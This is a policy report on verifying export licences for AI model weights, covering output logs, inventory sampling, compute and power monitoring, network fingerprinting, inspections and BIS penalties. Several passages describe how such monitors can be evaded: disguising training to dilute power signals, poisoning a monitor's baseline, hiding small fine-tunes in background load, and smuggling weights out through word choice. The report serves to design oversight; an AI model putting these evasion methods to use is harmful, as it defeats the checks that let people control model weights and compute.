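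On 8 September, a US government advisory accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and Moonshot declined to comment. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

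OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI had linked activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK also covered anonymous claims in October that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It noted that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to support these claims, and that similar outputs alone would not prove them.

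Account records can therefore support a much stronger case than a resemblance between models, but outsiders have to trust the company that holds them.

### Output records and limits on bulk generation

An exporter of weights has no such records, because the holder runs the model on its own computers. The holder needs no false accounts and can generate as much text as its chips allow. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. Twenty servers, each producing 5,000 tokens a second, could generate that many in under two days.

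The licence could require the holder to keep the records that a provider would otherwise have. A proposed condition, with limits open to negotiation, might read:

> The holder shall not train any model on outputs of the licensed weights, including text, probabilities and scores, unless this licence permits it. The holder shall keep the prompts and outputs of any customer or internal process that generates more than 10 million tokens in a day. It shall obtain approval before any customer or process generates more than one billion tokens in a month.

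A limit per customer does not affect ordinary chat services, but a holder could split a large job among many accounts. The logs should therefore record who controls each account and which jobs use similar prompts. Limits also do little against small datasets, since one such server could generate the 14 million tokens in the experiment by Sander and colleagues in less than an hour.

Keeping the text itself would make a later test much stronger. If the outputs carry a watermark, a tester with this record can detect them when they make up 1% of a student's fine-tuning data. The record can include plenty of text that the student never saw. In one experiment, 5% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked and only one-twentieth of the text used for testing had gone into training, yet the p-value was about 10^-16. Sander and colleagues also obtained p-values of about 10^-30 without a watermark,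 when they could read the student's probabilities and knew exactly which text to look for.

The records would need little storage space, since 16 billion tokens of text take up roughly 64 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger difficulty because the records could contain customers' confidential work. The holder could keep them encrypted on its own site and let the authority's program compare them with a suspect model, releasing only the scores. A dishonest holder could still leave jobs out, and comparing the records with chip use might not reveal the omission, because two days of activity on 20 servers would be easy to miss in a large data centre. The licence should therefore require serving software that counts tokens automatically and protects the counts from editing.

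## Copies and derivatives the holder does not show

All the tests described so far apply only to the model the tester receives. A holder could answer every prompt honestly, let inspectors read every file on its list, and still keep a forbidden model on a disk in another building. The inspectors would get correct test results without learning of the breach.

An authority has to ask separately whether the declared models are what the holder says they are, whether the inventory is complete, and whether a copy has left the site. A lineage test can help show whether the holder described its declared models honestly. It provides almost no evidence about models missing from the inventory, or about copies elsewhere until somebody finds one to test.

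*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly for treaties between states. Inspectors would check that declarations of AI chip use are accurate, and separately that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A sensible violator will try to evade the weakest check, so the chance of catching one is roughly the chance that this check works. Under a weights licence, leaving a model off the list is much easier than evading a good lineage test.

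### Testing a sample of the inventory

Suppose a holder lists 40 models, two of which breach the licence. Inspectors test 10 at random, and the test detects a breach 90% of the time. The chance that the sample contains neither breach is 30/40 × 29/39, or 55.8%. It contains exactly one 38.5% of the time and both 5.8% of the time. The chance of finding nothing is then

0.558 + 0.385 × 0.1 + 0.058 × 0.1² ≈ 0.597

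so the inspectors find at least one breach about 40% of the time.

This assumes that the holder listed both models. If there is only a 20% chance that it did, and otherwise it listed neither, every figure falls to a fifth:

| Models tested | Chance of finding a breach if both are listed | Chance if there is a 20% chance that they are listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 8% |
| 20 | 70% | 14% |
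| 40 | 99% | 20% |

Testing all 40 models takes four times the work and still misses four in five breaches. A better test would hardly help, because even a perfect one could catch no more than 20% of breaches.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Suppose the authority initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the holder has two forbidden models. If both would certainly be on the list, a clean test of all 40 listed models lowers that probability to about 0.4%. If there is only a 20% chance that they would be listed, it falls to about 26%.

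Nobody can measure that 20%, and it probably isn't fixed, because a holder that expects thorough testing has more reason to leave a forbidden model out of its inventory. But if the licence requires a full inventory, the omission is itself a breach, and it is easier to prove because an inspector who finds an unlisted model does not have to show where it came from.

### Comparing chip use with declared work

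An unlisted model still needs chips to train and run it, so inspectors can compare the work a holder declares with the work its chips have done. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this for large training runs:

1. Software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments and records the snapshot's hash.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, so that inspectors can check whether the run would have produced those weights.
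3. Governments track who owns the chips, so that a developer cannot train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. If each of 100,000 chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors need about 60 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. For the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about 400 times smaller, they need 24,300 inspections a year.

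Shavit excludes small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, and warns that people can copy finished weights without being detected. These exclusions matter for a licence because the holder starts with finished weights and may breach the licence by fine-tuning them.

#### A hidden fine-tune in a large data centre

Suppose the holder has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that peak. It secretly fine-tunes a licensed model with 400 billion weights on one billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, this takes

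6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

or about 1,670 chip-hours. A group of 128 chips could finish in 13 hours.

The data centre has 240,000 chip-hours available each day and 7.2 million in a 30-day month. The hidden run uses 0.7% of one day's capacity, or 0.02% of the month's. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so this ordinary variation is larger than the hidden run's share of a day's capacity.

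Inspectors would also have to estimate how efficiently the holder uses its chips. One formula that Baker and colleagues give is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If the inspectors assume 40% utilisation and the holder achieves 41%, they will overestimate the chip-hours used by the declared work by about 176,000 a month, enough for over 100 such fine-tunes. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, which avoids this error, but an honest holder with less efficient software may then be unable to account for all its chips.

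Solving the problem with Shavit's snapshots would also take a lot of work. If each chip saved one snapshot every ten days, the 128 chips would save about seven in total. The inspectors would have to examine roughly a third of the 10,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding one of those seven.

Accounting works much better for larger breaches. Training a new model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of the licensed model's output would take about 1.25 million chip-hours, or 17% of the month's capacity, not counting the compute used to generate the text. A holder would struggle to explain that as normal variation.

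#### Reading the work from electric current

A sensor on the power cable lets inspectors measure power draw without relying on the holder's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, use of a trained model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

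Disguised training is harder to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected only 48–88% of training that combined adapters with other work to dilute the signal. A second test, which looked for the moment when training updates the weights, raised detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson instead recorded what permitted work looks like, in this case answering prompts and idling, and flagged anything else. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, the shortest lasting about five seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

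The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, because the monitor sets its alarm threshold from samples of that work. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to 340 honest ones completely hid one kind of disguised training, and the monitor raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Permission to fine-tune creates a further problem, since a permitted fine-tune and a forbidden one would probably produce much the same current readings.

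A single meter for the whole building is more practical but less sensitive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a day, they still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

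These simulated runs used 90% of the data centre's peak power for AI work. The simulation treated four fine-tunes, each using 1.25% of the power, as part of the normal background. The hidden fine-tune in the example above uses 128 of 10,000 chips, or 1.28%, so this method would treat it as background too. The normal load also fluctuates widely. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes facility power falling from near full use towards an idle level of 20–25% within seconds.

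*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how much hidden computing a power record can rule out, and derives an upper limit. An authority could reasonably use power records to look for large undeclared projects, but should not treat a matching total as proof that there were no small ones.

#### Chips somewhere else

The holder can also do the work on rented chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing use from the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation and hours of use. The providers would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They would also need to share information with each other, since a customer can divide its work among several providers.

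Such reports would not cover chips that the holder or a partner owns privately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this gap in provider records generally. One server with eight chips could do the arithmetic for the example fine-tune in under nine days and would have enough memory to train an adapter on a compressed copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even data centres with hundreds of chips may be hard to exempt from monitoring. It is not realistic, however, to monitor every room that could hold one server.

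### Storage, network records and logs

Inspectors could look for unlisted models on the holder's disks by hashing the large files, comparing the hashes with the inventory and asking about any files that don't match. One machine reading five gigabytes a second would take 23 days to read 10 petabytes, and 100 such machines would take under six hours. An encrypted copy would look like random data, so the holder would have to decrypt it or explain what it was. This search can be thorough for the disks the holder presents, but it would miss a drive that someone took home.

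Network records can show a large transfer, but the holder's own records may be incomplete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes equipment that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would store the data, and the inspectors would keep the hashes. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would check against the declared work. The equipment would also rewrite technical fields and adjust timing, since either could be used to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues had designed the device but not built it.

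Random checks suit this problem quite well. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If a holder slowed the leak until only 0.01% of each day's records were false, 3,200 checks in one day would have a 27% chance of finding one, but ten days of checks at that rate would raise the chance to about 96%. These figures assume that the facility can recognise every false record it examines.

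An attacker who controls the server could also smuggle weights out in a model's answers by encoding them in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that checks whether the model could properly have produced each answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that such checks can limit the leak but not eliminate it. Some attacks that sent a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses.

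At 0.05 bits per token, sending a four-terabyte model would take 6.4 × 10^14 tokens, or about 200 years for twenty servers producing 5,000 tokens a second each. A one-gigabyte adapter would take about 19 days, so this route matters more for small files. The defence is mainly useful against a thief inside the holder's systems. A holder that wants to pass on the weights can carry out a disk, which is why Cankaya and colleagues also assume physical monitoring of the site.

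Tamper-evident logs make it harder to change the record. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the holder sends the latest hash to the authority every day. Deleting or editing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. But the chain stays intact if the software never recorded the copying, so inspectors still need records kept by someone other than the holder.

### Staff, visits and intelligence

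People may know about a model that appears in no record. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that managers cannot tell who reported something. There, they could see the declarations that concern their own work. For a weights licence, an inspector could show an engineer their department's inventory and ask what is missing.

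Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3. A fine-tune on 128 chips might involve only a few trusted people, and the researchers doubt that methods that rely on staff would be reliable for small-scale deployments. Interviews have the same weakness, although inspectors can question people separately and look for contradictions.

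Protected reporting is cheap and can start without new equipment. Baker and colleagues discuss anonymous reports, financial rewards and asylum. Asylum may be necessary because an employee who helps a foreign export authority could face prosecution at home. The host government's consent to the licence should therefore include a promise not to punish anyone who makes such a report, though the authority could not be certain of enforcing it.

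An unannounced visit gives the holder less time to remove servers or disguise cooling equipment. Inspectors should therefore begin by counting machines and tracing cables, then compare the running models with the inventory. Cameras and seals could cover the period between visits. Unannounced visits are possible only if the host government has agreed to them in advance.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the holder's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Inspectors can use an intelligence report to decide which building to visit or which company's product to test. The report is less useful as evidence in a dispute, because the agency may refuse to reveal its source and the holder cannot respond to a claim it has not seen.

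### When a copy appears elsewhere

A leaked copy sometimes becomes public. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. The Decoder reported that users tested it, found it unusually capable and speculated about its origin. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said that the leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark.

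The case closely resembles the breach a weights licence would try to prevent, because the copy came from an organisation that had received it legitimately. The weight-level test that later linked Miqu to Llama 2 would not have identified the customer, because Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 and anyone could obtain those weights. A separate mark in each customer's copy could have narrowed the search to one customer. In his statement, Mensch did not say whether Mistral used the watermark this way.

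Leaked weights can also surface as another company's product, or on a computer that police seize for some other reason. An authority could regularly search public model collections and send secret prompts to suspicious services. It would then need a weight-level test or a strong match on the mark to confirm a suspicion.

If these searches find nothing, the authority has learned little. The Miqu leaker's copy reached the public, but a military laboratory that received the weights could run them for years on a network with no outside connection. Suppose the authority puts the chance that a copy has leaked at 20%, and the chance that a leaked copy surfaces in any given year at 10%. A year without a copy surfacing lowers the 20% only to about 18%. Finding nothing is better evidence against careless leaks than against deliberate diversion, because people who post a model publicly want others to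 use it.

### How far nuclear safeguards are a guide

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between checking declared material and searching for undeclared activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished its work on possible undeclared material and activities. These 136 states all had an additional protocol in force, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. For 31 states without one, the IAEA also limited its conclusion to declared material.

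An export authority could keep the same distinction. It can usefully find that the declared models comply without claiming that the holder has no others.

The IAEA's experience also supports taking a full inventory at the start. Some states with little nuclear material have an older form of agreement that does not currently require an initial report on all of it. The agency says this significantly affects its ability to reach a sound conclusion about those states. The equivalent for a licence would be a list of the holder's models and computing sites before the weights arrive. Inspectors could then ask about every model that appears later.

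The comparison with uranium accounting fails because copying a file leaves no shortage. If someone removes uranium from a store, inspectors may discover the loss by measuring what is left.

Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA aim to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). That is roughly enough uranium to make a bomb, so a smaller loss is less urgent. Model weights have no such threshold, since one copy is enough to make any number of others.

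Nuclear material also differs from model weights in the physical traces it leaves. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that they had visited in 2019 and 2020. Iran had tried to clean the sites, but the IAEA (2025) concluded that they had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A carelessly deleted model can also leave recoverable data on a disk, but if the holder overwrites or destroys the disk, no trace of the weights will remain in the room.

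## From test results to a rating and a response

A lineage test produces a score, and someone must turn that score into a rating and decide how to respond. The check described here is hypothetical. It follows the existing procedure at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and assumes the licence contains the access terms proposed above.

A US developer has licensed a model with 400 billion weights to a foreign telecommunications company. The company may run the model for its customers but may not build other models from it. Its inventory lists the licensed copy and 40 other models, which the company says it built without the licensed weights.

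### A two-day visit

BIS selects the company after its public chat service gives the secret answer to 4 of 32 secret prompts in an unannounced test. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each prompt, it would match four or more about 3 times in 10,000. This result is too weak to support an accusation, especially if BIS tests many services, but it is good reason for a visit.

| When | Work | Who does it | What the officer must decide |
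| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks before | Fix the thresholds, choose control models and deposit the hash of the prompt pool | Statistician, compliance specialist | How many false alarms to accept |
| Five working days before | Send notice; the company stops deletions and sends its hashes within 24 hours | Officer, embassy | Whether to agree to a delay |
| Day 1, morning | Count the servers, hash every file and compare the results with the inventory | Data-centre engineer | Whether to accept an explanation for a changed file |
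| Day 1, afternoon | Query all 40 models | Machine-learning engineer | Which models need a weight-level test |
| Day 2, morning | Compare eight models' weights with the reference copy | Machine-learning engineer, statistician | Which second method to use for each match |
| Day 2, afternoon | Run the second method, hear the company's explanations and sign a joint record | Whole team | What to leave open, and for how long |
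| Within five days of the company's last reply | Recommend a rating to the supervisor | Officer, specialist | Which rating the evidence supports |

The least demanding and least intrusive tests come first. The 41 models take up about nine terabytes, which one machine can hash in 75 minutes at two gigabytes a second. If each model takes ten minutes to load and question, two servers can finish all 40 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If each weight-level test takes an hour, the two servers can compare eight models in a morning. These times are estimates, and larger models would take longer.

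Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* summarises what BIS tells foreign companies to expect. The notice letter identifies the transactions BIS wants to confirm, and the officer will want to meet someone who understands the business and someone who knows those transactions. Foreign recipients must also produce their export records on request. That duty doesn't cover running tests, so any requirement to run them must still come from the licence. When the export is model weights, the officer should also ask to meet an engineer who worked on the models.

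The host government may allow less than two days. A former US official, Nazak Nikakhtar, told Export Compliance Daily that China sometimes gave BIS only half a day for a check. In half a day, this team could hash the files and query perhaps half the models, but it could not read any weights. The licence should therefore state the length of the visit.

On the first morning, the hash of the model 8 file differs from the one the company sent after receiving notice. The company says that a scheduled training job overwrote the file, and it has no backup. In the afternoon, models 12, 23 and 31 score above the screening threshold. The officer selects these three for weight-level tests and adds five others at random, because query tests miss some derivatives.

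Five random picks are a weak safeguard. If the screen missed one derivative among the other 37 models, the five picks have only a 14% chance of including it. The team could also compare sampled weights from all 37, which is quick because it reads only a small part of each file.

### Why 40 tests need a strict threshold

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that 40 independent tests of innocent models raise at least one false alarm is

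1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

At a rate of one in a million, it is

1 − 0.999999^40 ≈ 0.004%

The results for one company's models may not be independent, because several may be versions of the same model. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is no higher than the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of tests, which is 40% at the loose threshold and 0.004% at the strict one. An authority that visited 50 such companies a year would run 2,000 tests. It could expect about 20 false alarms at the loose threshold, and would have a 0.2% chance of even one at the strict threshold.

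The loose threshold is still useful for screening, where a false alarm means an extra hour of testing. Suppose one of the 40 models is a derivative and the query test detects 88% of derivatives. On average, the screen will flag 0.88 derivatives and 0.39 non-derivatives, so about three in ten flagged models will not be derivatives. That error rate is fine for choosing which weights to read, but much too high for a rating that could cut off the company's supply of US chips.

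Showing by trial that a test meets the strict threshold of one false positive in a million would take about three million independent pairs of unrelated models. The Stemma study used 672 unrelated pairs. Even if a test produced no false positives on that many, its true rate could be as high as 0.45% at 95% confidence. An unfavourable rating should therefore rest on a test whose false-positive rate follows from its design, such as hidden-unit matching, the training-order test or a mark with randomly chosen secret answers.

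A stricter threshold also misses more derivatives. In the earlier example of a mark with 32 secret prompts, raising the threshold from five hits to six lowers the false-match rate from 16 in a million to about 0.7 in a million. But a derivative that kept only 20% of the secret answers would then go undetected 36% of the time instead of 20%. The authority can recover most of this loss by using more prompts.

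### Confirmation and the company's reply

Repeating a test guards against bad luck with the prompts, but it also repeats any mistake, such as loading the wrong reference file. The second method should have different weaknesses from the first. For example, a mark can rule out descent from a published ancestor, which hidden-unit matching cannot do.

In the invented check, hidden-unit matching finds no link between the reference copy and model 12 or any of the five random picks. Models 23 and 31 both match it, with p-values far below one in a million. The team then queries these two with fresh secret prompts. Model 23 gives none of the 32 secret answers, and model 31 gives 24.

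The company says it built both models from an older model the exporter had published. For model 23, it provides the starting file, whose hash matches the published model's, along with training logs and checkpoints from the whole run. The testers can rerun a short stretch between two checkpoints to see whether training leads from one to the other, a test that a forged log would probably fail. The missing mark supports the company's account, although someone could also have removed the mark.

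For model 31, the company has no early checkpoints, and descent from the published model would not explain the 24 secret answers. The company could still argue that the exporter's prompt list had leaked or that a supplier had sold it the model. A purchase from a supplier might affect who is to blame, but the company would still have a forbidden derivative.

The company may need time to find old training records, so ten working days seems a reasonable limit for its reply. It should also be able to have a second laboratory repeat the tests on the preserved files.

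### Choosing the rating

BIS gives each check one rating. The team should record a finding for every model and let the most serious one determine the rating, so this check is unfavourable because of model 31. The existing ratings could cover the main outcomes as follows:

| Finding | Proposed rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full access, matching hashes and no descent found in the models presented | Favourable, with a statement of scope |
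| A match that the licence permits or that reliable records explain | Favourable, with the explanation on file |
| A match at the strict threshold, confirmed by a second method, with no adequate explanation | Unfavourable |
| An unlisted model on the company's servers | Unfavourable, because the inventory was false |
| A match that inspectors could not confirm | Unverified |
| Refusal, missing checkpoints, a replaced file or degraded access | Unverified |

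The last row is open to dispute. BIS defines an unfavourable check broadly enough to include any sign of a violation, and losing a checkpoint would violate the proposed licence. But an unfavourable rating for a lost file would look the same in a later search as one for a diverted model. It would be better to rate the lineage question as unverified and record the breach of the access terms separately, so that BIS can still act on the breach.

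Access is degraded when the company provides less than the licence requires, for example by hiding output probabilities, leaving a filter on or allowing half a day instead of two days. If the tests still produce a confirmed match, the check is rated unfavourable. If they find nothing, it is rated unverified, because the missing access might have changed the result.

The US rule on the Unverified List would need adapting for weights. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the online text of the regulation, BIS may put a company on the list if the company cannot show what has become of the exported items. No holder of weights can prove that there are no other copies, so a strict reading would make every check unverified. The authority should instead ask the holder to account for the copies on its inventory, and should state that it has confirmed only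 those copies.

### What the record should say

Even if model 31 had not existed and model 8 had been intact, the tests would not have justified a finding of "no breach". They would not have shown whether the company had unlisted models, had sent a copy abroad or had used the licensed model for something forbidden.

The wording matters because an official who considers the company's next application may see only the word "favourable", which implies far more than a lineage test can establish. A better entry would be "no descent found in the models presented", followed by what the team tested and with what access. For the invented check, the record might read:

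> The holder presented 40 models at the named site on the stated dates. Inspectors hashed every file, queried every model with filters off and output probabilities available, and compared the weights of eight with the reference copy. The threshold for a match was one in a million per model. Model 31 descends from the licensed weights, and model 23 descends from the exporter's published model. Inspectors could not verify model 8 because the holder had replaced the file after notice. They found no descent in the other 37 models after comparing the weights of six and testing the other 31 by queries only. In trials before shipment, the query test missed 12% of derivatives. These findings do not cover distilled models, models missing from the inventory, copies held elsewhere or the uses of the licensed model.

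A favourable rating with such caveats would still help companies, though they may complain that it is worthless, because it confirms that they gave access and that their declared models passed. The case system should display the statement of scope next to the rating, since officials will not always open the attached report.

### From a repeat visit to penalties

**A repeat visit** is the natural response to an unverified result. For model 8, the team could look for a forgotten backup or examine the job that replaced the file. The team should return within weeks, while the logs and disks are still there.

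**Added conditions** could include monthly inventories or a move to sealed hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revise any licence without notice. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing and is responsible for meeting them unless they are directed at someone else, so the licence should name the holder as the party that must give access. The licence should also limit the number of copies, because US licences normally set a quantity for goods but not for software or technology.

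Licence conditions generally stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient once the item no longer needs a licence. If a company had received weights under a 4E091 licence, its access duties might have ended when BIS removed that entry in November 2026, although BIS could still have punished earlier violations. Diaz Trade Law advises exporters to require cooperation with end-use checks in their sales contracts. A contract for weights could also keep the access terms in force after the regulations change.

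**Suspension or revocation** stops further exports under the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also order the return or unloading of a shipment in transit, according to its *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. This is the closest thing to a recall in the licensing rules, but it is almost useless for weights, which can arrive within minutes. BIS reports that it detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, but seizing a disk does not remove the copies made from it.

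The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company on the **Unverified List** without proof of a violation. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company. For items that need no licence, they must first obtain a signed statement in which the company agrees to cooperate with checks on its transactions from the past five years. BIS removes the company once it completes a satisfactory check, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. In October 2022, BIS added 31 Chinese parties and removed nine that it had verified (BIS, 2022). A company listed for refusing tests of its weights could also get off the list through a later check, but by then it would have had time to delete the evidence.

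The Entity List is a heavier sanction. Since a 2008 rule in the Federal Register, the grounds for listing have included preventing a check by refusing access or giving false information. In October 2024, Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS was adding Small Leopard Electronics, a Chinese company already on the Unverified List, to the Entity List. BIS cited "dilatory and evasive conduct" during a check and a transaction connected to Iranian procurement.

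A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on Entity List entries. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so the effects of a false match could last for years. A listed company's sister company might go on buying chips unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists it too, because BIS has suspended a rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

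Adding a customer to the Entity List can affect software it already has. In October 2026 Lambda Research, a US maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), it had kept supplying updates to a customer after BIS listed that customer. BIS also treated USB keys that unlocked the software as controlled "access information". By the same reasoning, an exporter would probably need a new licence to send a renewal key to a listed holder of a sealed model, and without the key the model would stop working. A listed holder with readable weights would lose only updates and support.

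The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties* gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The administrative maximum was $374,474 per violation in January 2025, or twice the transaction's value, whichever was higher. If the holder had paid $20 million for the weights, the limit would be $40 million, but if the exporter had supplied them free to a joint venture, it might be only the fixed amount, however valuable the model was. BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges. It can act before an imminent violation by issuing a temporary denial order, one of the measures in the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

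BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and sent 455 warning letters. Its largest recent penalties were against US companies, including $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence. Collecting from a foreign holder with no US assets would be harder. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. By then, a diverted model may be far less capable than newer ones.

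### What a response can do after a copy has left

If the holder still has the forbidden derivative, the authority can demand that the holder withdraw it and delete the files. Inspectors can later check that the holder's services no longer use the derivative and that the known disks no longer contain it. They cannot confirm that every backup is gone, so a deletion certificate is useful mainly because the holder can be punished if it proves false.

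If another organisation has a copy, revoking the holder's licence will not stop that organisation from using it. The authority can also list the recipient, if known, but this may have little effect on a military laboratory with its own chips. The exporter can give cloud companies the hashes of the leaked files and use secret prompts it has not used before to search for altered copies. These steps may get a stolen model removed from public services without affecting private use.

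Host governments can sometimes apply more pressure than the exporting country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule may face import restrictions and new licence requirements. A similar warning for weights would give a government a reason to search for copies that foreign inspectors cannot reach, but it might also make that government less willing to admit a leak.

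These sanctions therefore work mainly by deterring holders from diverting the weights in the first place. If a holder expects a 20% chance of being caught, the loss must be more than five times the gain to deter it. For a commercial company, losing chips and access to the next model could be a loss that large. If a holder expects to be cut off anyway, the authority could require a large deposit in the exporting country before shipment, which would be easier to collect than a fine. If even that would not deter the holder, the authority should refuse the licence.
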